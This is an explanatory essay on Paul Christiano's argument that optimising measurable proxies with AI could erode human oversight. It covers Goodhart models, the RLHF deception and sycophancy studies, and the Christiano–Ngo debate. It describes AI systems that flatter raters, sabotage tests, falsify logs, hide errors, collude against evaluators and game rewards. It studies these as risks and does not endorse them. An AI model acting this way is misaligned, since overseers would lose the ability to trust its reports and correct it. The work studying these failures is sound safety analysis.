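# How optimising proxies with AI could erode people's ability to judge where events are heading

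## The argument in five steps

AI researcher Paul Christiano uses the phrase "You get what you measure" to describe how people could slowly lose control of their future, without an attack or any single disaster. Profit and the number of reported crimes are much easier to measure than whether people have good lives or society is fair. Christiano expects AI to help far more with the goals that are easy to measure. As companies, police forces and governments hand more of their work to AI, those goals would have more influence on where society goes, and people's own reasoning about the future they want would have less.

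The argument appeared in March 2019 as Part I of Christiano's short essay *What failure looks like*. The essay describes what could happen if researchers fail to solve alignment. In an interview with Filan (2021), Christiano said an AI system is aligned when it is trying to do what people want it to do. He thinks researchers will more likely than not succeed, so the essay does not predict that they will fail. He also wrote that none of its concerns were new.

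### Persuading Bob and helping Bob

Suppose a campaigner wants Bob to vote for Alice. The campaigner can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work, or build a good model of Bob's behaviour and search it for an action that would lead him to vote for Alice. Both methods work because the result is easy to see and comes soon, and neither requires any insight into Bob's interests.

Now suppose a friend wants to help Bob decide whether to vote for Alice, based on whether her winning would help create the kind of society he wants. The friend cannot learn to do this by trial and error, because the effects of an election take years to show and nobody can rerun it to see how the other candidate would have done. The friend has to understand what the advice does and why it should turn out well. Christiano adds that data still helps, but the friend needs this understanding to know what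 to learn from it.

He gives five pairs of goals that differ in the same way:

| Easy to measure | Hard to measure |
|---|---|
| Persuading someone | Helping them work out what is true |
| Making someone feel less uncertain | Adding to what they know |
| Raising the life satisfaction that people report | Helping them live good lives |
| Reducing reported crimes | Preventing crime |
| Increasing someone's wealth on paper | Increasing their real control over resources |

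The goals on the left can all serve as proxies, which are measurable quantities that people use in place of something they care about but cannot measure directly. Proxies are often sensible. If reports of burglary fall by half, the most likely reason is that there are fewer burglaries. But the first three rows measure what somebody thinks or feels, which can improve because the person's situation improved or because something influenced the person. Reported crime has a similar weakness, since it depends on one person making each report and another recording it.

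How far people can trust a proxy depends on how much optimisation pressure it is under, meaning how hard a system searches for whatever scores highest on it. A system that tests millions of messages and keeps the winners exerts far more pressure than a campaigner who tries three leaflets. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once people make it a target. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) warns that metrics applied naively in academia, medicine, business or public policy can distort a system and even undermine the original goal.

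Measurable goals are already easier to pursue than hard-to-measure ones, and institutions already lean towards them. Christiano argues that machine learning widens this gap because it lets people try a huge number of strategies and search an enormous space of possible actions.

The trial and error Christiano had in mind is done by developers, not by the AI. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, raised the objection that a capable AI does not work by trial and error, since a system with a detailed understanding of the world could reason its way to good advice for Bob. In that exchange, in the discussion under Ngo's essay *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI* (2021), Christiano agreed that such a system would understand what it was doing. But developers do not understand what goes on inside the system, so they choose among systems by looking at results. Results can show them which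 system wins Bob's vote, but give them nothing to select on if the goal is that Bob should decide well. Christiano made the same point in a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*. He said that the less time or understanding people have for the details of a decision, the more they have to train on outcomes, much as someone selecting an organism looks at how well it does and ignores how it makes its choices.

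The argument depends heavily on what a system learns from tasks that people can score. Ngo thought it might learn to follow instructions in general, including instructions to pursue goals nobody can measure. Christiano thought it might equally learn to do whatever the person giving instructions would rate highly, and he considered it an open empirical question which of the two a system would learn.

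### A police force that scores well

Suppose a city wants to be safe. It cannot measure safety directly, so it scores its police on the number of complaints and on how secure residents say they feel. At first the scores improve because officers answer calls sooner and treat people better. Eventually the easy improvements run out, but the pressure for better scores remains. Suppressing a complaint lowers the count as much as preventing its cause, and residents feel as secure when a failure is hidden as when it never happened, so the scores would keep improving even if the police turned to these methods. Christiano expects that a system under enough pressure will eventually create a false sense of security, hide information about its failures, suppress complaints, and coerce and manipulate citizens.

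Part of this has happened without AI. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, gives the example of CompStat, which US police departments use to track crime and police activity. Its figures affect officers' promotion and pay. Clarke reports that it made cities much safer at first, but that officers later under-reported and misreported crimes to keep the figures down. In one year in New York, official figures showed an 80 per cent fall in reported crime, while officers in interviews put the fall at about 40 per cent. These numbers are rough, because Clarke took them from a podcast. If they are near right, about half of the reported fall was real, which makes it hard to decide whether to keep the proxy. People eventually caught the tampering, but Clarke suspects that it would be harder to catch in a machine learning system, because outsiders can understand at least some of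 what most human institutions do.

Christiano sketches the same decline for three other institutions. Companies that AI steers towards profit end up manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, and resorting to extortion and theft. Investors who want to use their profits to change the world end up with advisers who manipulate them into thinking they have. Legislation that has to look effective ends up damaging people's ability to see problems, and supplies ever more convincing stories about where the world is going. This last case is the most serious for the argument, because legislation is one way a society would correct the other three.

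### The steps

The argument divides into five steps:

1. AI widens the gap between how well people can pursue measurable goals and how well they can pursue unmeasurable ones.
2. Those who pursue measurable goals gain resources and influence.
3. Under enough optimisation pressure, the best way to score is to mislead or bypass the people judging.
4. Human judgement cannot keep up, so people hand the repair of the proxies to trial and error as well.
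5. No moment comes that people widely recognise as the failure, and correction becomes impossible.

Clarke's own summary also has five points, but it goes directly from the spread of proxies to their divergence from what people want. Making deception a separate step is useful because researchers can test that step independently of the others.

The Bob example and the exchange with Ngo support step 1. The argument for step 2 starts from the observation that firms, governments and individuals all pursue a mixture of goals. In the 2021 discussion, Christiano argued that those who concentrate on the measurable ones are more successful, and so come to control a growing share of resources. He did not assume that competition would get fiercer, only that having a measurable goal would become a bigger advantage than before. The essay allows that some states may really slow this shift, but predicts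 that they will rapidly fall behind economically and militarily.

Step 3 concerns the evaluator, the person or system that judges whether an AI's output is good. The evaluator's score depends on both the state of the world and what the evaluator believes about it, so an AI can raise the score by changing either. In his talk, Christiano described a range of ways to change the belief. An AI can flatter the person rating it. If it writes code, it can anticipate the simple tests a reviewer will run and make them malfunction. It can falsify logs, or compromise a server so that anyone who investigates afterwards will probably find nothing wrong. In the most extreme case, AI systems acting together could prevent people from entering a bad score at all.

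Christiano does not expect systems to move along this range one stage at a time. A half-measure that people detect earns a low score, so training discourages it. The system may then learn to stop cheating, or it may learn to avoid only the kinds of cheating that people are likely to detect. He said it was unclear to him which would happen. So a drop in deception after people start to punish it does not by itself show whether step 3 has failed.

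Christiano expects that people will notice bad proxies and that repairing them will work for a time. In his interview with Filan, he compared the AI to an employee who cares only about performance reviews. If the employee fools a weekly review, the employer can start to count anything that looks bad a month later, which fixes every problem seen so far. The remaining problems are always slower to appear or more elaborate than those already fixed. This makes it hard to argue for drastic measures, because earlier repairs worked.

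*Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), a longer piece of fiction by Christiano, follows the repairs until people no longer control them. An AI financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with the auditors who value its output. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city, and they corrupt the communications so that all seems well. People respond sensibly to each case. They penalise fraud that comes to light later, use the corrected audit figures, and add satellites and more cameras. Meanwhile, automated factories are mostly making parts for other automated factories, and academics study the results as biologists study an organism. In the end, nobody can tell whether a factory makes widgets or weapons except by asking another AI system. Some AI auditors report no problem, while others, trained to be more sceptical, always report one but cannot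 demonstrate it in a way a person would understand. People can then no longer tell a real warning from a false one, because every system that could help them has itself learned from some measure, chiefly the absence of reported trouble.

This story proves nothing, but it shows what would have to be true for step 4 to hold. Christiano said it makes alignment somewhat harder, and society more competent, than he expects. He centred it on a world that goes from somewhat strange to unrecognisable in about three years, and thought it would be significantly less scary if the change took much longer, mostly because people would have time to solve the problems.

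Step 5 makes two claims. The first is that nothing will clearly alert people to the failure. Christiano expects many ordinary people to have a vague sense that something has gone wrong, but to push for badly aimed reforms. He expects real uncertainty among intellectual elites, because people will be getting richer for a while and the forces taking control will resemble corporate lobbying and other familiar failings. The whole system is also optimising for, among other things, the appearance of prosperity. The second claim is that the loss is permanent, because millions of systems, each pursuing its own simple goal, would together resist large-scale attempts at repair. Either claim could be true without the other, since people might see the failure clearly and be unable to undo it, or miss it for decades and still be able to. The essay supports the claim about recognition better than the claim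 about permanence, and Christiano has since qualified parts of his account.

He described the end state to Filan using the example of a very rich person who gives instructions to subordinates and finds that nothing ever happens. The person still owns everything on paper, but cannot find out what is going on or whom to hold responsible.

### Two ways for judgement to fail

There are two ways people could become less able to judge where events are heading. In a relative loss, their judgement stays as good as it was, but events become harder to judge. In an absolute loss, their judgement itself gets worse, for instance through lack of practice.

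In the 2021 discussion, Christiano wrote that human beings are currently almost the only thing steering the future. He expected AI to add other kinds of reasoning that can steer it too, and human reasoning to "lose out in relative terms". He thought people could still benefit enormously. In his story, people are healthier and better educated than before and have powerful AI tutors to explain the world to them, but they fall behind because the automated economy changes much faster than they can learn.

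Clarke describes another way absolute loss could happen. If AI systems did most of the work of doctors, lawyers and businesspeople, societies would probably save money by closing most of the schools that train people for those jobs, and people would lose the skills needed to take the work back. Christiano's example of legislation does not fit either description neatly. Lawmakers and voters could reason as well as ever and still go wrong, because something had tampered with the information they relied on.

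This distinction affects how to interpret the evidence. A study in which people lose a skill after relying on AI is evidence of absolute loss, but it doesn't show whether the world is becoming too hard to understand for people whose skills are intact. A tutor that makes students better at mathematics doesn't rebut Christiano's argument, because he already assumed that people would have excellent tutors.

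Part II of the essay describes a separate danger, in which training produces systems that seek influence, behave well while that serves them, and then fail together in a sudden breakdown. The argument in Part I doesn't depend on such systems. It covers the case where people get what they measure and the measure itself causes the harm.

### What could count as evidence

To test step 1, researchers could compare how much AI helps with tasks that can be scored quickly and cheaply and how much it helps with tasks that can't. Assessing results on the second kind is difficult because it usually requires slow expert judgement or a long wait. Testing step 2 would require economic evidence on whether organisations that use metrics to guide their decisions grow faster than others, and whether AI increases their lead.

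Step 3 is the easiest to test in a laboratory. Researchers can train a system against a flawed evaluator, withhold a better measure from training, and see whether the two scores diverge. They can then check records of deployed systems for the same divergence. In his talk, Christiano said that if reward hacking (scoring well on the training measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture) is a real problem, clear experimental evidence will probably come in advance. He also warned that getting from laboratory examples to failures in the wild would take some imagination.

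Experiments with people can test parts of step 4 by measuring how often evaluators accept wrong work as right, whether they do so more often as the work gets harder, and whether AI assistance offsets any increase. A result for one task and one generation of models is weak evidence about whether assistance will keep up with harder work over many years.

Experiments mostly cannot test step 5. Historical cases in which people could not reverse a change they regretted, and arguments about what would hinder a reversal, offer some guidance. A lack of alarm is little evidence for or against step 5, because reports would look much the same whether everything was going well or the world had reached that step.

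## Mathematical models of a proxy under pressure

Steps 1 and 3 both concern what happens as something searches harder for a high score, which theorists can study without training an AI system. Their results depend heavily on what is wrong with the proxy. Some flaws waste part of the search, some cancel its benefit, and some leave people worse off than if nobody had searched.

### Choosing the highest score

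The simplest flaw in a proxy is random error. Suppose an employer gives every applicant a test and hires whoever scores highest. Each score is the applicant's true ability plus an error. Ability and error are independent, and both follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

Ability and error then contribute to the score in exactly the same way, so on average each accounts for half of it. An applicant who scores 4 has an expected ability of 2. The averages for the winner are:

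| Applicants | Winner's score | Winner's true ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

With 1,000 applicants, the score overstates the winner's ability by about twice as much as with ten. But the winner's actual ability is also about twice as far above average, so the employer still benefits from the wider search. This is the mildest form of Goodhart's law, and it gives the employer a reason to discount high scores but still use them.

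The same arithmetic gives some support to step 1. Suppose the employer also cares about a second quality, such as honesty, that is harder to measure, so the error has a standard deviation of 3. The quality then accounts for only a tenth of the variance in the score. The best-scoring of ten applicants has an expected true value of 0.49, and the best-scoring of 1,000 has 1.03. If the employer could measure the quality exactly, those figures would be 1.54 and 3.24. The wider search improves the result with either kind of measurement, but it also increases the advantage of exact measurement from about 1.1 to about 2.2. The ratio between the two results stays at about 3.2.

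So easier search can widen the gap in step 1 without making anyone worse at pursuing the harder goal. The calculation favours the harder goal by assuming that the employer has a score for it at all. Christiano's point about helping Bob was that there is often no such score to select on.

### Errors with heavy tails

Very large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution but much more common under a heavy-tailed one, where the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Financial returns are a familiar example of heavy tails.

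*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that heavy-tailed error can remove the gain from selection entirely. The proxy is again true value plus an independent error, and only items that score above a threshold are selected. If the error has a heavy tail, and the tail of true value is sufficiently lighter, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value of the selected items back down to the average of all items, which is what choosing at random would give.

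The hiring example also shows this if ability stays normally distributed but the error follows Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails. About one applicant in 22 then scores above 3, and these applicants have an average ability of about 0.9. About one in 7,000 scores above 20, but their average ability is only about 0.15. Practically nobody could reach 20 through ability, so a score that high almost always comes from a very large error. With normal errors, the top one in 7,000 would have an average ability of about 2.7.

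Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the error is independent of true value and its tail is light enough, true value keeps rising as the threshold rises, without limit if there is no limit on how valuable an item can be. One of their counterexamples shows that light tails are not enough without independence. Suppose the test is exact for very able and very weak applicants, but has an error with a standard deviation of 2 for anyone within one standard deviation of average ability. The error has light tails and averages zero at every level of ability. Yet nearly all the very highest scores go to ordinary applicants, because a large error on an ordinary person is far more common than extraordinary ability. The average ability of the top scorers therefore levels off at one standard deviation above average, the upper end of that ordinary range.

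These results matter for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people would score highly. Developers usually collect human ratings, train a second model (the reward model) to predict them, and use its predictions as the score. The reward model always has some error, so developers often penalise the trained model for behaving too differently from the original, hoping to keep it where the reward model is accurate.

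With heavy-tailed error, the penalty can't guarantee that. A model could behave exactly as before almost all the time but, very rarely, produce an output that the reward model enormously overrates. Kwa and colleagues proved that such a model can have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small penalty while being no more useful than the original.

They then scored tens of thousands of texts with two open reward models. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that this particular failure is not common in such models today. They could search only a tiny part of the possible texts, though, and they think real errors are probably not independent of quality. That dependence could explain why quality has fallen under pressure in some training experiments even without heavy tails.

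Developers can avoid the heavy-tail problem by capping the reward, but a cap can introduce a new flaw. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a system that trades stocks. If its reward stops changing beyond a certain profit or loss, it has no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming a huge one.

### Leaving something out

A proxy can also be perfectly accurate about what it measures but leave out something else that people value. Suppose a town gets value √*a* + √*b* from two goods, *a* and *b*, so each extra unit of a good adds less value than the one before. The town can have at most 100 units in total, and the proxy counts only *a*.

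| *a* | *b* | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 20 | 10.8 |
| 60 | 40 | 60 | 14.1 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 10.0 |

At first the system uses up 40 units of spare capacity, which does the town no harm. Once that capacity is gone, the system can raise *a* only by taking from *b*, and the town ends up slightly worse off than it started. The proxy rises throughout, so anyone watching only the proxy would see no difference between the two stages.

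In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modelled a system that optimises a proxy covering only some of the attributes of the world that people care about. They assumed that resources are limited, so the attributes eventually have to be traded against each other, and proved that if the system settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its lowest possible level. They also identified conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large, whatever method the system uses and whichever attributes the proxy leaves out.

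The theorem has two main conditions. Loosely, the first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, which diminishing returns can ensure. The second is that at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to do serious damage. In the town example, *b* cannot fall below zero, so the loss is small. If the town had begun with ten units of each good, optimising the bad proxy would have raised its value from 6.3 to 10.0. The theorem is therefore most worrying for goods that can fall very far, such as trust or public safety, and less worrying where a law or a physical limit sets a tolerable minimum.

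Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrated their model with a feed that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but reward the system for only the first two. As the system optimises, total value rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. The same eventually happens whichever two of the four the designers choose. The numbers are invented, so the example shows how such a feed could go wrong but gives no estimate of how often real feeds do.

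Economists have studied a similar problem for decades. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) connects this work to principal–agent models, in which an employer designs incentives for a worker whose actions the employer can only partly observe. In those models too, rewarding what is measurable can lead the worker away from what the employer wants.

A proxy may also fail by rewarding something that is only a means to an end. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent can pass through a useful intermediate state on the way to its real goal. Reaching the goal brings a large reward, but the agent then spends a very long time in an ordinary state. If the proxy also gives a twentieth of that reward for each moment in the intermediate state, the agent scores best by staying there and never pursuing the goal. This small error in the proxy causes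 a severe failure because the agent can collect the small reward over and over.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also considered a person who checks the world at regular intervals and can change the proxy or switch the system off, rather than setting one proxy permanently. If the system might sacrifice any amount of a good that the proxy omits to raise the proxy slightly, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. If the system takes from omitted goods only what it needs to increase the measured ones, the person can keep gaining by choosing a proxy that covers the goods that matter most at the margin, and changing the proxy when different goods come to matter most.

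In the town, an extra unit of *a* is worth more than an extra unit of *b* at the start, so a proxy that counts *a* is a sensible choice. Once *a* passes 40 units, an extra unit of *b* is worth more. A person who keeps switching the proxy to whichever is worth more at the time can move the town towards an even split, where its value peaks at 14.14.

The theorem supports the idea that people can repair bad proxies, but only under strong assumptions. The person has to see how every good is doing, including the ones the proxy leaves out, and know which matter most. The system must not change the world too much between checks or interfere with the person's ability to change the proxy. Christiano's story about automated factories breaks all of these assumptions, so it is consistent with the theorem. The assumptions describe what people would need to preserve to avoid that outcome.

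### Raters who see only part of the work

The models above are of little use for understanding step 3, because none of them includes an evaluator whom the system could mislead. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adds one. In its model of RLHF, the AI does some work and the rater sees only part of what happened, such as a log file. The rater forms a belief about what probably happened and rates the work by its average value under that belief. The training method treats the ratings as if the rater had seen everything, so it rewards the AI for work that appears valuable to the rater, whether or not it is.

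The difference between apparent and real value has two parts. Sometimes the rater overestimates the work, and sometimes the rater underestimates it. Averaged over everything the AI does,

apparent value − real value = overestimation − underestimation.

If one AI looks best to the rater, another really is best, and neither is best in both respects, then the first has a higher apparent value and a lower real value than the second. Apparent value minus real value is therefore larger for the first AI, which can happen only if the rater overestimates it more, underestimates it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the greater overestimation deceptive inflation, which means making the work look better than it is. They call the reduced underestimation overjustification, which means giving up real value to make a good impression.

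Overjustification is less obviously a failure, since it gives the rater a more accurate picture. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends the whole of a weekly one-hour meeting telling a supervisor about last week's work. The supervisor is better informed, but the student makes less progress than if they had described the work in 15 minutes and used the rest of the hour to plan what to do next.

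The two worked examples involve an AI that installs software while a rater reads the log. In the first, the AI can hide error messages. If the log contains nothing about the installation, the rater can't tell whether the AI hid a failure or never tried. A rater who rarely suspects a hidden failure will prefer a clean log to one with an error, so the AI learns to hide its errors.

In the second example, a successful installation leaves nothing in the log by default. The AI can instead choose a detailed log, which the rater finds tedious to read. The best behaviour is to install the software and keep the default log. But when Lang and colleagues simulated a rater who was 90 per cent confident that an empty log meant success, the AI learned to skip the installation. When the rater was only 10 per cent confident, the AI installed the software but produced the tedious log, so making a rater more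 suspicious can replace one failure with another.

Neither failure requires the AI to intend to deceive anyone, because both depend only on which behaviour earns the highest ratings. The result concerns the best possible score, so it doesn't establish whether a real training run would find the misleading behaviour or how much harm that behaviour would do.

Experiments can measure something close to these definitions. If each answer is either right or wrong and the rater accepts or rejects it, the overestimation error is the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted. Researchers usually report the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that the rater accepts. A rise in that rate after training would be a sign of deceptive inflation.

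Partial sight does no harm in one case, when the rater knows exactly how the AI behaves and reasons perfectly about the consequences. Apparent and real value are then equal on average, and the rater could give correct ratings without looking at the log at all. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, but it helps show that the failures come from missing information combined with beliefs that don't keep up with what the AI is doing.

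Lang and colleagues tested whether developers could correct for what the rater cannot see, using a training method that included an exact model of how the rater formed beliefs. In three of four small simulations, this method produced the best behaviour when the ordinary method did not, although they attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the AI still learned to hide errors. In some settings, the ratings don't contain the information that training would need. For example, a successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the AI suppressed error messages, so developers cannot learn from any number of ratings how much the rater would mind the suppression.

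The real situation could also be worse than the model. In the model, the rater sees a record that depends only on what happened, whereas many AI systems report on their own work. Lang and colleagues mention an AI that manages someone's money and tells them the money is growing when it is not, but they leave such false reports out of their analysis.

### Sudden shifts and stable flattery

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) gives a reason to expect that, if training does push an AI towards misleading people, the change would sometimes not be gradual enough to notice. A small change in the reward can make only a small difference to the best score an AI can achieve, but it can completely change the behaviour that achieves that score.

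This happens when several actions tie for best. Suppose an honest answer and a persuasive wrong answer both earn a reward of 0.800, and the AI happens to give the honest one. If a slight change in the reward model raises the wrong answer's reward to 0.801, the best-scoring AI will give the wrong answer every time. If the AI had been choosing at random among four tied answers, it would go from giving the wrong one a quarter of the time to always giving it. Ties and near-ties are probably common in language, because an answer can be written in many ways that a rater would like equally well.

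Xu interprets one experiment, in which RLHF made wrong answers more convincing to human raters, as a jump of this kind. That is possible, but the theorem doesn't establish it. The theorem concerns tiny changes to the reward when actions tie for best, and the experiment didn't show that there was a tie or that the shift was sudden. A steady drift towards persuasive answers would also fit the result.

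Developers can prevent such jumps by also rewarding the AI for keeping its choices varied, a method called entropy regularisation. Xu proved that behaviour then changes smoothly with the reward. In the example with two answers, a moderate amount of regularisation would raise the AI's share of wrong answers from 50 per cent to only about 52 per cent. However, the AI then sometimes chooses an answer that it rates as worse. The method would also make a bad change easier to notice but would not stop it, because it does not correct a reward model that scores the wrong answer higher.

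A later model deals with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with people even when they are wrong. A system optimised for approval will flatter raters who approve of flattery more often than honesty, but Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) found in *Epistemic Traps* that flattery can persist even when raters prefer honesty. In their model, the AI treats honesty and flattery as two ends of a single scale, so an estimate that raters approve of flattery 60 per cent of the time implies that they approve of honesty only 40 per cent of the time. The AI therefore cannot represent raters who like both.

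Suppose raters approve of honest answers 80 per cent of the time and flattering ones 60 per cent. An AI with an accurate picture of them would be honest, but if one with the flawed picture begins by always flattering people, it sees 60 per cent approval, concludes that honesty would get 40 per cent, and keeps flattering them. If it begins by always being honest, it sees 80 per cent approval and stays honest. With these numbers, the AI settles into flattery if it initially flatters people more than three-quarters of the time.

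What happens in the long run depends on whether each kind of answer wins approval more than half the time:

| | Flattery approved less than half the time | Flattery approved more than half the time |
|---|---|---|
| **Honesty approved more than half the time** | Always honest | Either habit can persist |
| **Honesty approved less than half the time** | Switches back and forth | Always flatters |

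So raters have to approve of honesty more than half the time and of flattery less than half the time; just preferring honesty isn't enough. If real systems behaved like this, mild disapproval of flattery would not remove it, which would make the repairs in step 4 harder.

The weak point is the single scale, which assumes that approval for the two kinds of answer must add up to 100 per cent. The 50 per cent boundaries come directly from that assumption, and it is unclear whether any real model learns something so crude from training. Xu and colleagues tested the predictions on models from six families and found broadly the pattern in the table. They placed a short history of choices and rewards in the prompt and let each model choose again, 50 times in a row, without training it. The results are therefore evidence about how models respond to feedback during a conversation, and only indirect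 evidence about what RLHF does to them.

The same researchers used a similar approach to study whether punishment deters deception. In their game, honesty earned 10 points, successful deception earned 100, and getting caught lost 100, so deception had the higher expected score only if the chance of getting caught was below 45 per cent. When the instructions led models to believe that this chance was very low, they kept deceiving almost every time, even as the real chance approached 100 per cent. Models that began by believing it was very high stayed honest even when there was no risk. The experiment shows that a fixed belief can outweigh repeated evidence, but it doesn't show that training would produce such a belief, because the researchers supplied it themselves.

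### Evaluators who learn and societies with many goals

Most of these models assume that the evaluator's behaviour doesn't change. The rater who reads the log always draws the same conclusion when it mentions no failure, and the raters in the flattery model approve of flattery at a constant rate. Real evaluators learn, so a supervisor who discovers that a clean log concealed a failure will be more suspicious of the next one, may ask for a different kind of record, and can warn others. For step 4 to hold, systems would have to find new ways of looking good faster than evaluators learn to recognise them. None of the proofs compares those two speeds. Only the model of omitted goods includes a person who responds to what the system does, and its outcome is good if that person can see enough and act in time.

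The models also describe a single system, usually with a single proxy, so their results may not apply to a whole society, where institutions can have conflicting aims. A police force may want fewer reported crimes, while a newspaper wants a story about crimes that the police failed to record. In the town example, if one agency increases *a* and an equally strong one increases *b*, the town might end up near an even split, with almost the highest possible value. But if the town also cared about a third good that neither agency counted, both would take from it, and adding more agencies of the same kind would make matters worse. Which case is more like a real society depends on what its institutions collectively fail to measure, which can't be determined from the mathematics.

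The models also can't show how close any real institution is to the point where a proxy starts to do harm. They measure optimisation pressure as a number of applicants, a threshold or the time a system has been running, and nobody knows how to convert a company's computing budget or a government's use of AI into those units. Even with a proof that value eventually falls, the fall could begin next year or a century from now.

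## Whether measurable goals would win out

Mathematics can show what happens when a system pursues a proxy hard enough, but not whether companies and governments would let one do so, or whether those that did would outgrow the rest. Ngo questioned both possibilities in his 2021 essay and in the long discussion with Christiano that followed. By the end of that discussion he was more sympathetic to the argument. He added a note that he no longer fully endorsed his section on it, because he had taken Christiano to be describing narrow systems with little understanding of the world. Several of his objections don't depend on that reading and apply directly to steps 1 and 2.

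### What competition punishes

Step 2 assumes that organisations with measurable goals beat organisations without them. Ngo thought this was true only where success depends on people who watch a metric. Elsewhere, he argued, pursuing a bad metric hurts an organisation. A company that maximises revenue growth is more likely to go bankrupt than one that seeks sustainable growth, and a company that maximises short-term customer retention loses its customers in the long term. He made an exception for organisations that depend on politicians' favour, if the politicians look only at simple measures. But he doubted that politicians feel much pressure to do well on such measures themselves, since they ignore most of what economists recommend for raising GDP.

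Christiano replied that making money, gaining users and surviving for a long time are also easy to measure. Firms can work towards them because this quarter's figures lead fairly smoothly into those for the next ten years. He thought non-profits with a bottom-line metric also seem better at pursuing whatever the metric captures. In his view the advantage comes mainly from internal coherence and stability, presumably because people who share a metric can agree on what counts as progress.

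This answers the point about bankruptcy, but it also changes the prediction in step 2. The winners are now organisations that look after their own long-run interests, rather than those that chase crude metrics. Whether that is bad for everyone else depends on how they do it. A firm can stay profitable for fifty years by making good products or by capturing its regulator, and its accounts may look the same either way. Bankruptcy only removes metrics that harm the company using them, so metrics that harm only other people can persist.

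A lot therefore depends on who bears the harm when an AI system games its measure. In a later discussion with Christiano, one critic compared using such a system to employing a dishonest member of staff or cutting corners in the accounts. Companies already spend money to avoid those problems because they suffer the consequences themselves. Another participant thought carbon emissions were a better comparison. A company could train away the failures it noticed and see its results improve, while society still bore a risk that nobody had removed. Case records could help to show who usually bears the harm. Competition will discourage bad proxies if the companies that deploy faulty systems usually lose money soon afterwards, but not if the harm usually falls on customers, taxpayers or later generations.

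Ngo also thought that competition was too weak to force anyone to pursue measurable goals. The biggest technology companies had hundreds of billions of dollars in reserve, governments could punish even the largest firms, and a society that AI had made rich could tolerate a lot of inefficiency. Christiano disagreed fairly strongly about competition but didn't think the point was central.

| Growth of the other group | Slower group's resources after 50 years | Slower group's share of the total |
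|---|---|---|
| 3 per cent | 4.4 times the original | 50 per cent |
| 4 per cent | 4.4 times the original | 38 per cent |
| 8 per cent | 4.4 times the original | 9 per cent |

The slower group never comes close to failing, and it does equally well in absolute terms in every row. Reserves can keep an organisation from going bankrupt, but they don't stop its share from shrinking. On Christiano's account, AI moves the world towards the lower rows of the table even if competition doesn't intensify.

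The table assumes that the gap lasts for fifty years, that nobody taxes the faster group, and that the faster group is the one with measurable goals. Ngo questioned the last assumption. He thought innovation and exploration drive modern economies more than optimising metrics does, and innovation is hard to measure. If he is right, organisations that tolerate vague goals may grow faster. Researchers could compare growth in similar firms that rely on metrics to different degrees, before and after they adopt AI, and check whether the gap widens. They would have to include industries that depend on new ideas, where the two views differ most.

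Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, thought this process was well under way before machine learning. Commenting on *What failure looks like*, he asked whether it described a future catastrophe or current events. He thought civilisation had little ability left to achieve anything that a short feedback loop can't measure. Even in a community of people who worry about such things, he found it almost impossible to persuade anyone by appealing to unmeasurable concerns. This is one person's impression, but Christiano also held that institutions already favour measurable goals. If they do, there should be historical evidence of it.

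The historical evidence is mixed. In the same essay, Ngo pointed out that ending the slave trade was very expensive for Britain, as the Civil War was for the United States. He credited both mainly to the moral concerns of elites, backed by public feeling. Both countries accepted large, measurable losses for a goal that no balance sheet recorded, and both could still compete with other states afterwards. So the existing pull towards measurable goals is weak enough for a determined society to overcome. We can't tell from these cases whether it would stay that weak once AI did most of the work.

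### Efficiency and autonomy

In earlier writing, Ngo doubted that competition would push institutions far towards measurable goals. Five years later, his *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* (2026) describes several cases in which he thinks people have given up, or would give up, something hard to measure for something easy to measure. It defines autonomy roughly as the ability to survive and pursue one's plans even when others are hostile. Economists can estimate a country's gains from trade much more easily than the value of being able to withstand an enemy.

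His clearest example is American manufacturing. Firms moved production abroad because it was cheaper, and mainstream economists supported free trade because of its benefits. Ngo writes that most US military supply chains now depend on Chinese production. Another example is the proposal to replace income tax with a tax on the value of land. A community centre that earns almost nothing would owe as much as a shop would on the same plot, and might have to move or close. Many economists would count that as a gain, because the land would go to a more productive use. Ngo worries about this because he thinks groups partly sheltered from the market, such as churches, universities and the Amish, produce many of the new ideas and ways of life that societies later learn from.

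In the manufacturing case, competition between firms favoured the measurable goal, which fits step 2. But on Ngo's account, China gained power over the United States by keeping its autonomy, so competition between states favoured the goal that is harder to measure. Christiano predicts that states which hold back will fall behind militarily, whereas here the country that pursued efficiency became more vulnerable. Step 2 may therefore hold in markets and fail in rivalries between states, at least where an enemy can exploit what a state has neglected.

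Ngo lists Christiano among the thinkers who rely heavily on economic abstractions, and doesn't offer any of this in support of him. He admits that such thinkers correctly predicted how AI would spread through society and how much investment it would attract. One explanation he considers is that economic forces matter most while institutions are stable, but struggles over power decide what happens over longer periods. If that is right, a decade of good forecasts is weak evidence of which goals will prevail in the end.

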